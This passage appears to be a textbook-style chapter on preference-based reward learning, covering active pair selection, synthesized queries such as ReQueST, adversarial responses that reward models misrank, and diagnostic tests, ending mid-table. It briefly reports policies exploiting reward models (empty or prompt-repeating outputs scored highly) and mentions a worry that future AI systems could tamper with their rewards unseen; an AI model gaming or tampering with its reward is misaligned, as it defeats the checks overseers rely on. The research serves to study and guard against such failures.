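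The engineer should report these results separately from those on familiar data. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) does this for reward models that estimate a partial solution's chance of leading to a correct answer. It measures calibration on MATH500, which resembles the data used to adjust the estimates, and on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, which were not used in the adjustment. The adjustment reduced calibration error overall, except where the original reward model was already well calibrated. The AIME results test a shift to different problems, but not a shift caused by optimizing against the reward model.

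If a learned judge replaces the raters, its errors distort the check. Afrin and Shihab propose using two judges with independent errors, ideally two different kinds of judge, such as an exact answer checker and a language model. They compute the ensemble's error against each judge and take the covariance of the two results, so that the judges' mistakes cancel on average. This worked in simulation. On real math problems, 80 pairs were far too few for a useful guarantee, which they estimate would take about 100,000. On open-ended prompts, where no exact checker exists, two learned judges from different model families had a correlation of −0.21, so they did not rank responses in a similar order.

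A cheaper check, which needs no judge, is to compare how often a property appears in the policy's output and in the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues found the overuse of lists this way, and an engineer can track length, copying, formatting and similar properties during training. When the share of lists rises from 8% to 50%, raters can compare lists with prose versions of the same content, even if every reward model in the ensemble scores the lists higher.

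## Choosing which pairs to compare from an existing pool

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 recorded robot clips and can pay for 200 comparisons. The clips form 499,500 possible pairs, so raters will see only a tiny fraction of them. The engineer could draw the 200 pairs at random or use *active learning*, which chooses them in rounds. In each round, raters judge a small batch, the engineer retrains the reward model, and an *acquisition function* scores the remaining pairs by how useful a rater's answer would be. The highest-scoring pairs form the next batch.

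### Two pairs predicted at 50%

Suppose an ensemble of four reward models predicts how raters will judge two candidate pairs, one of walking clips and one of jumping clips. For the walking pair, all four models predict that raters will choose the first clip 50% of the time. For the jumping pair, they predict 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%. The average is 50% for both pairs, but only raters' choices on the jumping pair can show which models are wrong.

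*Expected information gain* measures this difference. If member $k$ predicts $p_k$ and the average prediction is $\bar p$, the gain is

$$I = H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

$H$ is the entropy of the answer, which is 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. For the walking clips, the average prediction and each member's prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is 0. For the jumping clips, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit but each member's prediction has only 0.47, so the gain is about 0.53 bits. If a rater picks the first jumping clip, the members that predicted 90% become nine times as credible as the others.

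*Entropy sampling* uses only $H(\bar p)$, so it scores both pairs at 1 bit. It can also misrank pairs. If the members predict 95%, 95%, 95% and 5% for a third pair, the average is 72.5% and the entropy is 0.85 bits. Entropy sampling would select the walking clips first, although the third pair has a gain of 0.56 bits.

*Ensemble disagreement* depends only on how many members favor each clip. If a share $v$ of the members favor the first clip, the score is $v(1-v)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 for the jumping clips. The score would also be 0.25 if the members predicted 51%, 51%, 49% and 49%, even though the information gain would then be only 0.0003 bits.

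### Volume removal and identical clips

Sadigh and colleagues introduced *volume removal* in 2017 for learning rewards in robotics. The engineer keeps a large set of candidate reward functions, each with a weight. After every answer, the engineer multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability it gave to that answer, and the total weight lost is the volume removed. The next query is the pair that removes the most volume under its less productive answer. For two clips, that amount is

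$$\min\{\bar p,\;1-\bar p\}.$$

This score depends only on the average prediction, so the walking and jumping clips both get the maximum of 1/2, and so does a pair that shows the same clip twice. Every candidate predicts 50% for the identical pair, so either answer halves every weight, and rescaling restores the weights exactly. The engineer learns nothing, even though the answer removed half the volume. Deleting duplicates from the pool does not solve the problem, because two nearly identical clips score almost as high while their information gain is close to zero.

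### D-optimal design

Statisticians studied how to choose experiments long before reward models existed. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the information from a set of comparisons is the curvature matrix of the Laplace approximation without its prior term. This matrix is built from the feature differences within the pairs and counts evenly matched pairs most heavily. A *D-optimal* design chooses the pairs that maximize the matrix's determinant, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true reward weights probably lie.

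In the example of 104 comparisons, the matrix with its prior had 26 for facts and 2 for length on the diagonal, so its determinant was 52. Adding an evenly matched pair that differs by one fact raises the determinant to 52.5, while adding one that differs by one unit of length raises it to 58.5. Under the normal approximation, the information gained about the weights is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new determinant to the old, which is 0.007 bits for the fact pair and 0.085 bits for the length pair. D-optimality and information gain are therefore closely related, although D-optimality needs only one model.

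D-optimality favors the pairs that add the most information, which aren't always near-ties. If responses can differ only in length and its weight isn't zero, a pair predicted at exactly 50% has two responses of equal length, and comparing them adds nothing. A larger difference in length adds information until the answer becomes too predictable, and the most informative pair has a predicted preference of about 92%. When several features differ, a near-tie can be informative, for example if one response has more facts and the other a better length.

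Two related criteria are A-optimality, which minimizes the average variance of the weights, and G-optimality, which minimizes the largest variance among a chosen set of predictions. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) prefer D-optimality because it requires neither a matrix inverse nor a list of the responses the model will later score.

| Rule | Pairs it favors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
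| Entropy | Predictions near 50% | One model's scores |
| Largest reward gap | Predictions near 0% or 100% | One model's scores |
| Ensemble disagreement | Members split over the winner | Training several models |
| Information gain | Members confident but opposed | Training or sampling several models |
| Volume removal | Average prediction near 50% | Sampling several models |
| D-optimal | Large feature differences in poorly measured directions, with an answer still in doubt | One model's features and a matrix as wide as the feature list |

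Scoring the pairs often takes little compute. Five models can score 1,000 clips in 5,000 evaluations, and the rest is arithmetic on the results. Retraining the five models after each batch usually takes longer. Choosing a whole batch jointly is harder because there are too many possible batches to score them all. Shen and colleagues approximate the D-optimal batch by starting with every candidate included, calculating how much the determinant depends on each pair, and keeping the pairs that affect it most.

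### Recorded control data

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, chose queries from recorded trajectories and then trained policies on the same recordings, without running new trials. They first checked which benchmark tasks need a learned reward. On one dataset from a hopping robot, a policy trained with a constant reward scored 1,193, while one trained with the true reward scored 1,152. They therefore focused on five tasks where policies trained with uninformative rewards did substantially worse than those trained with the true reward.

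Simulated raters always preferred the clip with the higher true return. In the mazes, training began with 5 random pairs and added one chosen pair per round. The running task began with 50 pairs and added 10 per round. The table gives policy scores averaged over three runs, scaled so that random behavior scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
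|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Running | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Robot kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Ensemble disagreement beat random selection on four of the five tasks. Shin and colleagues write that it won on all five, but in their results random selection scored 21 points higher in merging traffic. Dropout with information gain lost to random selection every time, so a good acquisition function does not make up for poor uncertainty estimates. Scores well above 100 also show that policy performance is a rough measure of reward quality, especially with three runs.

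The recordings did not need to contain the whole desired behavior. One of the researchers used clips of a robot moving between random points to teach it to circle a maze counterclockwise, although no recording showed a complete circuit. In another task, the pool held 1,000 trajectories of a cart with a swinging pole moving at random. The pole spun counterclockwise in view for an average of 72 of 200 steps in these trajectories, compared with 190 under the trained policy. In both cases, the pool contained the parts of the behavior, and the comparisons indicated which parts to combine.

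Zhou and Biyik also varied the acquisition function in their tests of five ways to estimate uncertainty. Active selection matched or beat random selection with all five methods only when it used information gain. Disagreement and entropy were less reliable. Disagreement may have done better for Shin and colleagues because their simulated raters made no errors, so even a close pair had a definite answer. Zhou and Biyik's simulated raters answered with Bradley-Terry noise. Information gain subtracts the noise that each model predicts, while counting votes leaves it in.

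Zhou and Biyik's Kalman-filter method, Preference EKF, drew 100 reward models from its distribution, while the ensemble they compared it with had only five. Preference EKF still did best when every method used five. But with labels from crowdworkers, none of the methods predicted held-out answers well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between people, which a single reward function cannot represent.

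### Eight rules on the same language-model data

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing pairs, including random choice, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters generated the responses, and existing reward models provided the preference labels. In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts with 10 responses each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs. They used each rule to select between 125 and 1,000 pairs for labeling from a random 20,000 of these. The reward model they trained was a small network that took fixed text embeddings as input. They tested how well it ranked 500 new responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was.

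D-optimal selection and a variant that also counts information from earlier rounds did best and varied less between runs. Both worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. Entropy sampling, choosing the largest reward gap, and a batch version of information gain were less stable. Shen and colleagues suggest that the embeddings were already close to linear features, which suits D-optimal selection because it was designed for weighted sums.

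In a two-dimensional example with a known reward, entropy sampling mostly compared points of similar reward, much as random selection did. The largest-gap rule compared extreme points with many others. D-optimal selection spread its comparisons widely and often compared several points with the same point, which links them in the comparison graph.

Learning was also faster under every rule when the pool included pairs of responses to different prompts. Such pairs can determine the constants that comparisons within a prompt leave undetermined. A reward model can easily label these pairs, but a person may not know how to choose between a good recipe and a good explanation of tax law.

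### A guarantee for every prompt

Random selection may miss a rare prompt whose features matter. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) construct a case with $N$ prompts and two responses to each. Every response has two features. Subtracting the worse response's features from the better one's gives $(1,0)$ for all but one prompt and $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ for the remaining prompt. The true reward weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the better response's reward is higher by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

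If raters see only ordinary prompts and always choose the better response, the best-fitting weight vector that is no longer than the true one is $(\alpha,0)$. It ranks every ordinary pair correctly, but on the rare prompt it scores the worse response $\alpha/2$ higher than the better one. With $N=10{,}000$, 100 random comparisons and the value of $\alpha$ that Das and colleagues choose, this error occurs at least 98% of the time.

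Their algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), looks for the pair whose reward gap has the largest standard deviation, over all prompts and all pairs of responses. They prove that, with high probability, the reward lost by following the learned model is small on every prompt at once:

$$\max_x\Big[\max_y r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,\pi_T(x))\Big]\;\lesssim\; d\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{T}}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of features, and $\pi_T(x)$ is the response the model selects. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits logarithms and a factor for the size of the weights. Halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons. The number $\kappa$ grows as answers become more predictable, from about 150 if reward gaps can reach 5 to about 22,000 if they can reach 10. The theorem also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

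A guarantee for the worst prompt is valuable if an error on a rare prompt could do serious harm. The constructed example matters much less for average quality, because the model is wrong on one prompt in 10,000.

In an experiment with GPT-2 on film reviews, a reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 available comparisons, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with 10% chosen by APO beat one trained with the random 40% on 60% of prompts. Das and colleagues also found a 60% win rate for APO over random selection with Gemma-2B on Anthropic's dialogues, where both methods used 2,000 comparisons. However, they had deliberately raised the share of close pairs in the training pool, which they acknowledge puts random selection at a disadvantage. Pairs with a reward gap below 1 made up 56% of the pool, compared with about 43% of the original dialogues.

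### The case for near-ties

APO keeps asking about a pair while its reward gap is uncertain, even if the winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels when the goal is to rank every pair correctly. Suppose one gap is estimated at 3, give or take 2, and another at 0.2, give or take 0.5. The 3-point gap is more uncertain, but it is almost certainly positive, while the sign of the 0.2-point gap is unknown. Their greedy rule therefore scores each pair by

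$$\text{half-width of its confidence interval}-|\text{estimated gap}|.$$

The scores are −1 and 0.3, so the rule asks about the closer pair.

The paper calculates the saving in a simple case with $d$ pairs, each depending on its own feature. All the gaps are 1 except for one small gap, $\varepsilon$. A rule that considers only the width of the intervals needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to establish every winner, because it divides the labels almost equally between the pairs. The greedy rule needs on the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 labels for the first rule and 200 for the greedy rule, ignoring constants and logarithms. A more elaborate algorithm has a general guarantee on the number of labels, which depends on the actual gaps. When those gaps are bounded, the guarantee's leading term is within a constant factor, ignoring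 logarithms, of the minimum number of labels any method would need.

The saving depends on how much the order of a near-tie matters. If two responses differ in reward by 0.1, choosing the worse one loses only 0.1, so an engineer who wants good outputs might prefer to label other pairs. Zhao and Jun, however, want a reward model that ranks all responses, including the ones it would never select.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, with frozen features and batches of 50, the greedy rule had the highest held-out accuracy over 50 random splits. D-optimal selection did well early but improved slowly after that. Sampling the closest pairs without regard to their uncertainty started slowly but nearly caught up. The reward models were also used to choose among eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models evaluated the choices. The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives,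 though its lead over D-optimal selection was small and some confidence intervals included zero.

### When random selection did as well

The candidates in these experiments came from a fixed dataset or an unchanged policy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead studies online DPO, in which a judge labels new pairs from the current policy throughout training. It compares random selection with a rule that first picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest reward gap. The table gives win rates against the starting policy on harmlessness prompts, averaged over three runs.

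| Judge | Policy | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Active selection was about as good as random selection with Skywork and worse with GPT-5-mini. It also took 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, compared with 9 for random selection.

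Win rates alone were not a reliable measure of quality. In one run with Gemma-2B and a safety reward model called Beaver, all 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500, yet the win rate was above 70%. On standard ability tests, active selection helped in some fragile settings. With Gemma-2B and an older, weaker reward model as the judge, accuracy fell by 12.4 points on average under random selection but by only 0.4 under active selection. Results varied widely between runs, since only some collapsed under random selection.

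Oh and colleagues suggest that pairs from the current policy are already varied and relevant, so a selection rule can improve little on a random sample. They add that modern pretrained models need only modest steering. They tested one active rule, two data sources and policies of up to 7 billion parameters, leaving open what happens at 70 billion or more.

The choice of rule probably matters here. A large predicted gap means the model already favors one answer, so the label adds little if that prediction is correct. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, tested an earlier version of this rule and found that it worked well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. They think the rule helps early in training, when many confident predictions are wrong, but later wastes labels on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

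Lin and colleagues' own method, ActiveDPO, scores a pair by how unusual its effect on the policy's parameters would be. It calculates the gradient of the reward gap between the two responses, compresses it to 8,192 numbers and favors pairs whose gradients point in directions that earlier pairs did not cover. It updates its record of covered directions after each choice, so a batch does not fill with near-copies of one pair. In each round of the experiments, ActiveDPO chose 50 of 3,000 pairs from the current policy. It gave higher average rewards than random selection on summaries and long answers, for policies from three model families. However, the same reward model supplied the labels and the final scores. Lin and colleagues also note that selection methods tend to differ less on larger models, which fits Oh and colleagues' explanation.

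### When selection can pay

Selection helps most when the pool contains a few informative pairs among many redundant ones. Suppose only 1% of a pool of 100,000 pairs differ in length, and the rest differ in facts. Among 1,000 random comparisons, about 10 concern length, and if the pairs are evenly matched, the standard error of the length weight is about 0.63. Choosing 500 pairs of each kind instead lowers that error to 0.09, but raises the error for facts from 0.06 to 0.09. If half the pool differed in length, random selection would achieve the same result.

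The cost of a label also matters. Three extra minutes of computing are negligible if a doctor spends an hour judging the batch. But if a language model supplies the labels, an engineer could run 20 cycles of random selection in the time Oh and colleagues' active rule took for one. A fair comparison therefore fixes the total cost of labeling and computing as well as the number of labels.

Selecting pairs by uncertainty can also leave large gaps in coverage. Zhao and Jun built a pool of 100 pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs had wide reward gaps and differed in many directions. The other 40 were near-ties that, apart from their small reward gaps, all differed along one shared direction. Sampling the closest pairs used most of the labels on the near-ties and left the other directions poorly measured. This rule established the winner for far fewer pairs than any other, including random selection.

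Errors that all the models share are harder to detect. When every member of an ensemble overrates lists, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' study, disagreement and information gain are low, so raters may never see the comparison that would expose the mistake. Similarly, D-optimal selection cannot target a property that the features do not represent.

If raters do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, a rule that oversamples close pairs also gives those pairs more weight in the final scores. An engineer can limit these problems by reserving perhaps a fifth of the budget for random pairs. Some of these should be kept out of training and used to estimate accuracy on the pool, because pairs chosen for their difficulty do not represent it. The random pairs can also reveal a confident error that the acquisition function would have missed, if the pool contains an example of it.

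## Constructing queries about behavior that has not occurred

An acquisition function can only rank the behavior in its pool. If every recorded drive stays on the road, the reward model has to extrapolate to score a crash. Crashing a real car to record one would cause the harm that the reward model is meant to help prevent. In *query synthesis*, the engineer instead uses a model of the environment to construct the missing behavior, then asks a rater to judge it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a method for neural-network reward models, called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization").

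### The trolley problem

Reddy and colleagues illustrate the need for such queries with the trolley problem. A train is heading down its current track, and the conductor can divert it to another. A consequentialist wants as few people as possible to come to harm. A deontologist will not harm anyone by diverting the train, even to save more people. With some example numbers, their choices are:

| People on the current track | People on the other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist |
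|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Stay | Stay |
| 3 | 0 | Divert | Divert |
| 1 | 4 | Stay | Stay |
| 5 | 1 | Divert | Stay |

The first three rows show situations that are common in training, where one track is empty or the current track has fewer people. Both reward functions fit every answer about these situations, no matter how many are collected. They differ only in the fourth row, where one reliable answer would decide between them. The members of an ensemble might disagree about that row, but nobody would notice without constructing the case and scoring it.

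### How ReQueST constructs a query

ReQueST starts with recordings of an agent acting at random, with no rater involved. From these it learns a generative model of trajectories,

$$p(\tau)\;\propto\;p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The first factor is the probability of the starting state, and the others describe how the environment responds to each action. When states are images, an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers (32 in the car-racing task). The search for a query changes these numbers, and a decoder turns them back into an image.

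ReQueST's raters label each transition in a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe instead of comparing pairs, and an ensemble of four networks learns to predict the labels. Each label has a fixed reward, for example 1, 0 and −10 in the navigation task. If the ensemble predicts that a transition there is 60% likely to be good, 30% neutral and 10% unsafe, its reward is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Because the labels have a fixed zero, they avoid the undetermined constant that comparisons leave. Reddy and colleagues note that pairwise comparisons could be used instead.

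In each round, ReQueST constructs one trajectory for each of four objectives:

| Objective | What the search maximizes | Reason | Typical result in car racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Disagreement among the networks | The label is likely to change the model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | Total predicted reward | Exposes behavior the model overrates | The car follows the road around a bend |
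| Low predicted reward | The negative of that total | Adds unsafe examples, which are rare in recordings | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Novelty | Distance from labeled trajectories | Adds variety while uncertainty estimates are still poor | The car stands still |

The uncertainty objective uses the same formula as the expected information gain for selecting pairs from a pool, but applies it to labels and averages the result over the transitions.

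An unrestricted search could produce meaningless images, so ReQueST adds a realism term:

$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_\tau\big[J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)\big],$$

where $J$ is one of the four objectives and $\lambda$ sets the weight on realism. Suppose one trajectory has an objective value of 0.6 and a log-probability of −5, and a stranger one has values of 0.9 and −20. With $\lambda=0$, the search prefers the stranger trajectory. With $\lambda=0.1$, the totals are 0.1 and −1.1, so it prefers the more realistic one. At the strictest setting, written $\lambda=\infty$, the search chooses only the starting state and the actions, and the environment model determines everything that follows.

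After the rater labels the four trajectories, ReQueST retrains the networks on all the labels so far and constructs new queries. It repeats this until the rater is satisfied with what the model scores as good and bad. The deployed agent then plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward.

This correction occurred in the navigation task, where an agent moves around a square that contains a goal and a trap. The first demonstrations moved up and to the right until they reached the goal, so the reward model extrapolated that going further in that direction was also good. The first high-reward queries therefore appeared in the upper right corner, beyond the goal. After the user labeled them neutral, later high-reward queries clustered inside the goal.

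### Navigation and car racing

The "users" in these experiments were programs that knew the true reward. They never made mistakes, and they could label any image, however strange.

In the navigation task, the agent started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner, near the trap, during the test. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that collected real trajectories in the training environment, one by following the current reward model and one by acting at random. With ReQueST, the reward model learned to recognize all the unsafe states although no agent had visited any, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models did not learn to recognize any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

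The researchers had designed this task to favor constructed queries. Each query was a single jump from the start to any point in the square, though a real agent could move only a hundredth of the square's width per step. Sampling points at random from the same generator also worked, but needed more labels. Much of the advantage therefore came from querying the whole square. When the test started from the same corner as training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse.

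Car racing is a harder test because the states are images and the environment model is learned. Here the starting states were the same in training and testing, but ReQueST still earned more true reward than either baseline. The baselines' trajectories lacked variety and rarely left the road, so their reward models could not reliably distinguish good, neutral and unsafe driving.

The best weight on realism, $\lambda$, differed between tasks. Navigation required $\lambda=0$ because realistic movements from the starting corner would not have reached the trap. Car racing worked best with $\lambda=\infty$. When the search could alter the states freely, it produced incomprehensible clips even with a high $\lambda$, so the researchers had to start each clip from a real frame.

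Removing the four objectives one at a time had different effects across tasks. In navigation, only removing uncertainty hurt. In car racing, removing low predicted reward hurt most, because few other queries showed unsafe driving. In handwritten digit recognition, novelty helped at first but later wasted labels on images that looked alike. These results come from three runs per setting, but they give little reason to expect one objective to be enough in every task.

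### Imagined clips shown to people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. In their three-dimensional game, an agent tries to eat three apples without falling off a platform. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the platform, and the researchers trained an environment model on the recordings. Contractors then watched short clips generated by this model and drew a curve for each, showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. In 10 hours, they drew 500 curves for clips of random actions and 200 for clips optimized for high or low predicted reward.

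The resulting agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for an agent moving at random. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward ate all three, but it fell off the platform more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them caused by contractors' mistakes while exploring. The researchers also added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, so the agent's performance was not due to the learned reward alone.

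When the reward model was trained on the three labels from the original ReQueST instead of curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. With curves, the reward model could learn from every approach to an apple.

Many of the clips were hard to read. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long scenes sometimes turned into a jumble of colors. Contractors had instructions to draw zero if they could not tell what was happening. Zero is in the middle of the scale, so an unreadable fall gets a better score than a clear one. Leaving such clips out, as Christiano and colleagues did when raters could not compare two clips, avoids the false label but leaves the behavior without any label.

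Robot routes are easier to show. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) constructs both the routes and the environment for each query. Its method samples reward functions that are plausible given the answers so far, and generates trajectories by supposing that each one is correct. For the trolley problem, the method would suppose first that the conductor is a consequentialist and then a deontologist, and look for a situation where the two would choose differently. In a user study of the method, *CRED* (2026), people compared pairs of routes drawn as arrows over a picture of the task and rated how easy each choice was, which helps to identify queries that people cannot answer. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) asks users for safety justifications along with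 their preferences between imagined trajectories.

People may be unable to judge a hypothetical behavior even when they see it clearly. Reddy and colleagues give the examples of a long plan for managing public transit and a sequence of drug treatments. Rahtz and colleagues worry that future systems could tamper with their rewards in ways people do not recognize.

### Errors in the environment model

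The generator also has a covered region. In the digit task, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, but Reddy and colleagues had trained the generator on all ten. It could construct a 3 because its training data included 3s. In the navigation task, they wrote the rule for the agent's motion by hand, so the generator was accurate everywhere in the square.

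To test what happens when the generator has seen no accidents, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with a fall, retrained the environment model and collected new curves. The deployed agent was about as safe as before. The remaining recordings still showed contractors walking close to the edge, and the instructions told them to give the lowest score to any clip in which the agent came too close. Some dangers have no such warning zone. The researchers give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. They suggest recording drops of plastic cups, in the hope that the environment model generalizes to porcelain.

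A wrong environment model can also mislead raters who answer sincerely. *RENEW* (2026) describes an imagined agent that reaches a maze's exit by passing through a wall. A rater may prefer this trajectory because it is faster, and the reward model then learns to favor an impossible shortcut. *RENEW* instead asks raters which trajectory is physically plausible and uses their answers to correct the environment model.

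More preferences about rewards would not correct it. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, bound the return that a policy loses when it is learned entirely from recordings and comparisons. For comparisons of recorded trajectories, and leaving out logarithms and other factors, the bound has the form

$$\text{lost return}\;\lesssim\;\frac{C_T}{\sqrt{N_o}}+\frac{C_R}{\sqrt{N_p}},$$

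where $N_o$ is the number of recorded transitions and $N_p$ the number of comparisons. $C_T$ and $C_R$ are coverage coefficients for the environment model and the reward. More comparisons shrink only the second term.

Pace and colleagues also have a method that uses a learned environment model to construct trajectories for comparison. It is optimistic about rewards, so it selects behavior that might be best, but pessimistic about transitions that the recordings cover poorly. It outperformed choosing pairs from the recordings, but its guarantee still depends on how well the recordings cover the best policy.

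### Responses that a reward model misranks

A language model can write a new response to any prompt, so engineers don't need a separate model of the environment to construct queries. The difficulty is finding responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, find them with *controlled decoding*, in which a second score influences the language model's choice of each word.

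To find bad responses that score too high, they start with a policy trained on reversed preferences, $\pi^-$, which tends to write bad responses. At each step they take its five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and choose the one that maximizes

$$r(x,[y_{<i},v])+\alpha\log\pi^-(v\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the response so far and $v$ the candidate token. The first term raises the learned reward, and the second keeps the text fluent, much like the realism term in ReQueST. To find good responses that score too low, they start with a policy trained on the correct preferences and steer toward low reward.

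One prompt in their data asks how to launch a cyberattack on a financial institution. Both recorded responses describe ways to do it, and they score 3.3 and 2.1. A constructed response that advises against the attack, with erratic spelling and capitalization, scores −1.2. If the aim is harmlessness, that ranking is wrong, though a rater who also cared about writing could reasonably object to the spelling.

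Pathmanathan and Huang constructed variants for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranked most confidently. They paired each misranked variant with the other response in its original pair, which enlarged the Anthropic dialogue dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, and retrained the reward model from scratch. They then altered test responses by adding padding, or by repeating harmful words, misspelling them or putting them in capitals. The retrained models lost less accuracy than the originals on average, though they did slightly worse with capitals.

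On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second safety dataset, BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. Fine-tuning the existing model on the new pairs alone, instead of mixing them with the original data, lowered accuracy on BeaverTails to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

No person labeled the constructed responses. The training labels rest on the assumption that a policy trained on good preferences writes good responses and one trained on reversed preferences writes bad ones. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked this assumption on a sample of responses, and Pathmanathan and Huang suggest also collecting human preferences on them. The search is also limited to tokens to which the policy assigns high probability. Allowing ten or more candidates at each step exposed more overrated bad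 responses but made the text less readable.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, asked people to check the failures they found. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write responses that one reward model scores above average but a second scores very low. Four annotators compared these responses with ordinary ones, using 50 pairs for each reward model under attack. They judged the constructed response worse in 100% of pairs for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, and the larger Nemotron model gave them to text without punctuation. Training an ordinary policy against the same reward models for three times the usual number of steps produced such failures in only 18% to 24% of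 pairs.

A learned judge would have been a poor substitute for the annotators. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 405B agreed that the attack had succeeded in only 24% of pairs. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the constructed responses may fool learned judges too.

For training, they added about 1,000 constructed responses to the preference data, automatically marking each as worse than an ordinary response. If the success rates of 79% and 83% applied here, about a fifth of these labels would be wrong or involve ties. Even so, policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before, when evaluated with other language models and a larger reward model. Adding more than 1,000 made the results worse, perhaps because the constructed responses were too similar. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF.

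After two rounds of retraining, Adv-RM's search stopped finding failures. Some may have remained, because Adv-RM, like any method that relies on an ensemble, misses the errors that its reward models share. A person has to suspect those errors and write a comparison that tests for them.

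## Testing on unjudged behavior in control and robotics

In a simulated task, researchers can find a reward model's errors without suspecting them in advance. They write the true reward themselves and use it to answer the comparisons, so they can later score any behavior exactly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used this setup for a test with four steps:

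1. Measure the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, to rule out ordinary failures such as too little data.
2. Train a policy on the learned reward.
3. Score that policy's behavior with the true reward.
4. Train another policy on the true reward, and see which of the two policies the learned reward scores higher.

When a policy trained on the learned reward behaves badly, the last step is to check whether the reward or the reinforcement learning is at fault. If the learned reward scores this policy at 45 and the good policy at 3, reinforcement learning worked and the reward is wrong. If the scores are reversed, training failed to find good behavior that the reward scores higher. The reward may then be sound, although a better search could still find bad behavior with an even higher score.

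### Reacher, Feeding and Itch Scratching

Tien and colleagues applied the test to three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. To get trajectories of varied quality, the researchers replaced between 0% and 100% of a well-trained policy's actions with random ones. They used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs among 324 trajectories, so the comparisons contained no errors. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. The policy results are averages over three runs.

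| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the reward model | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
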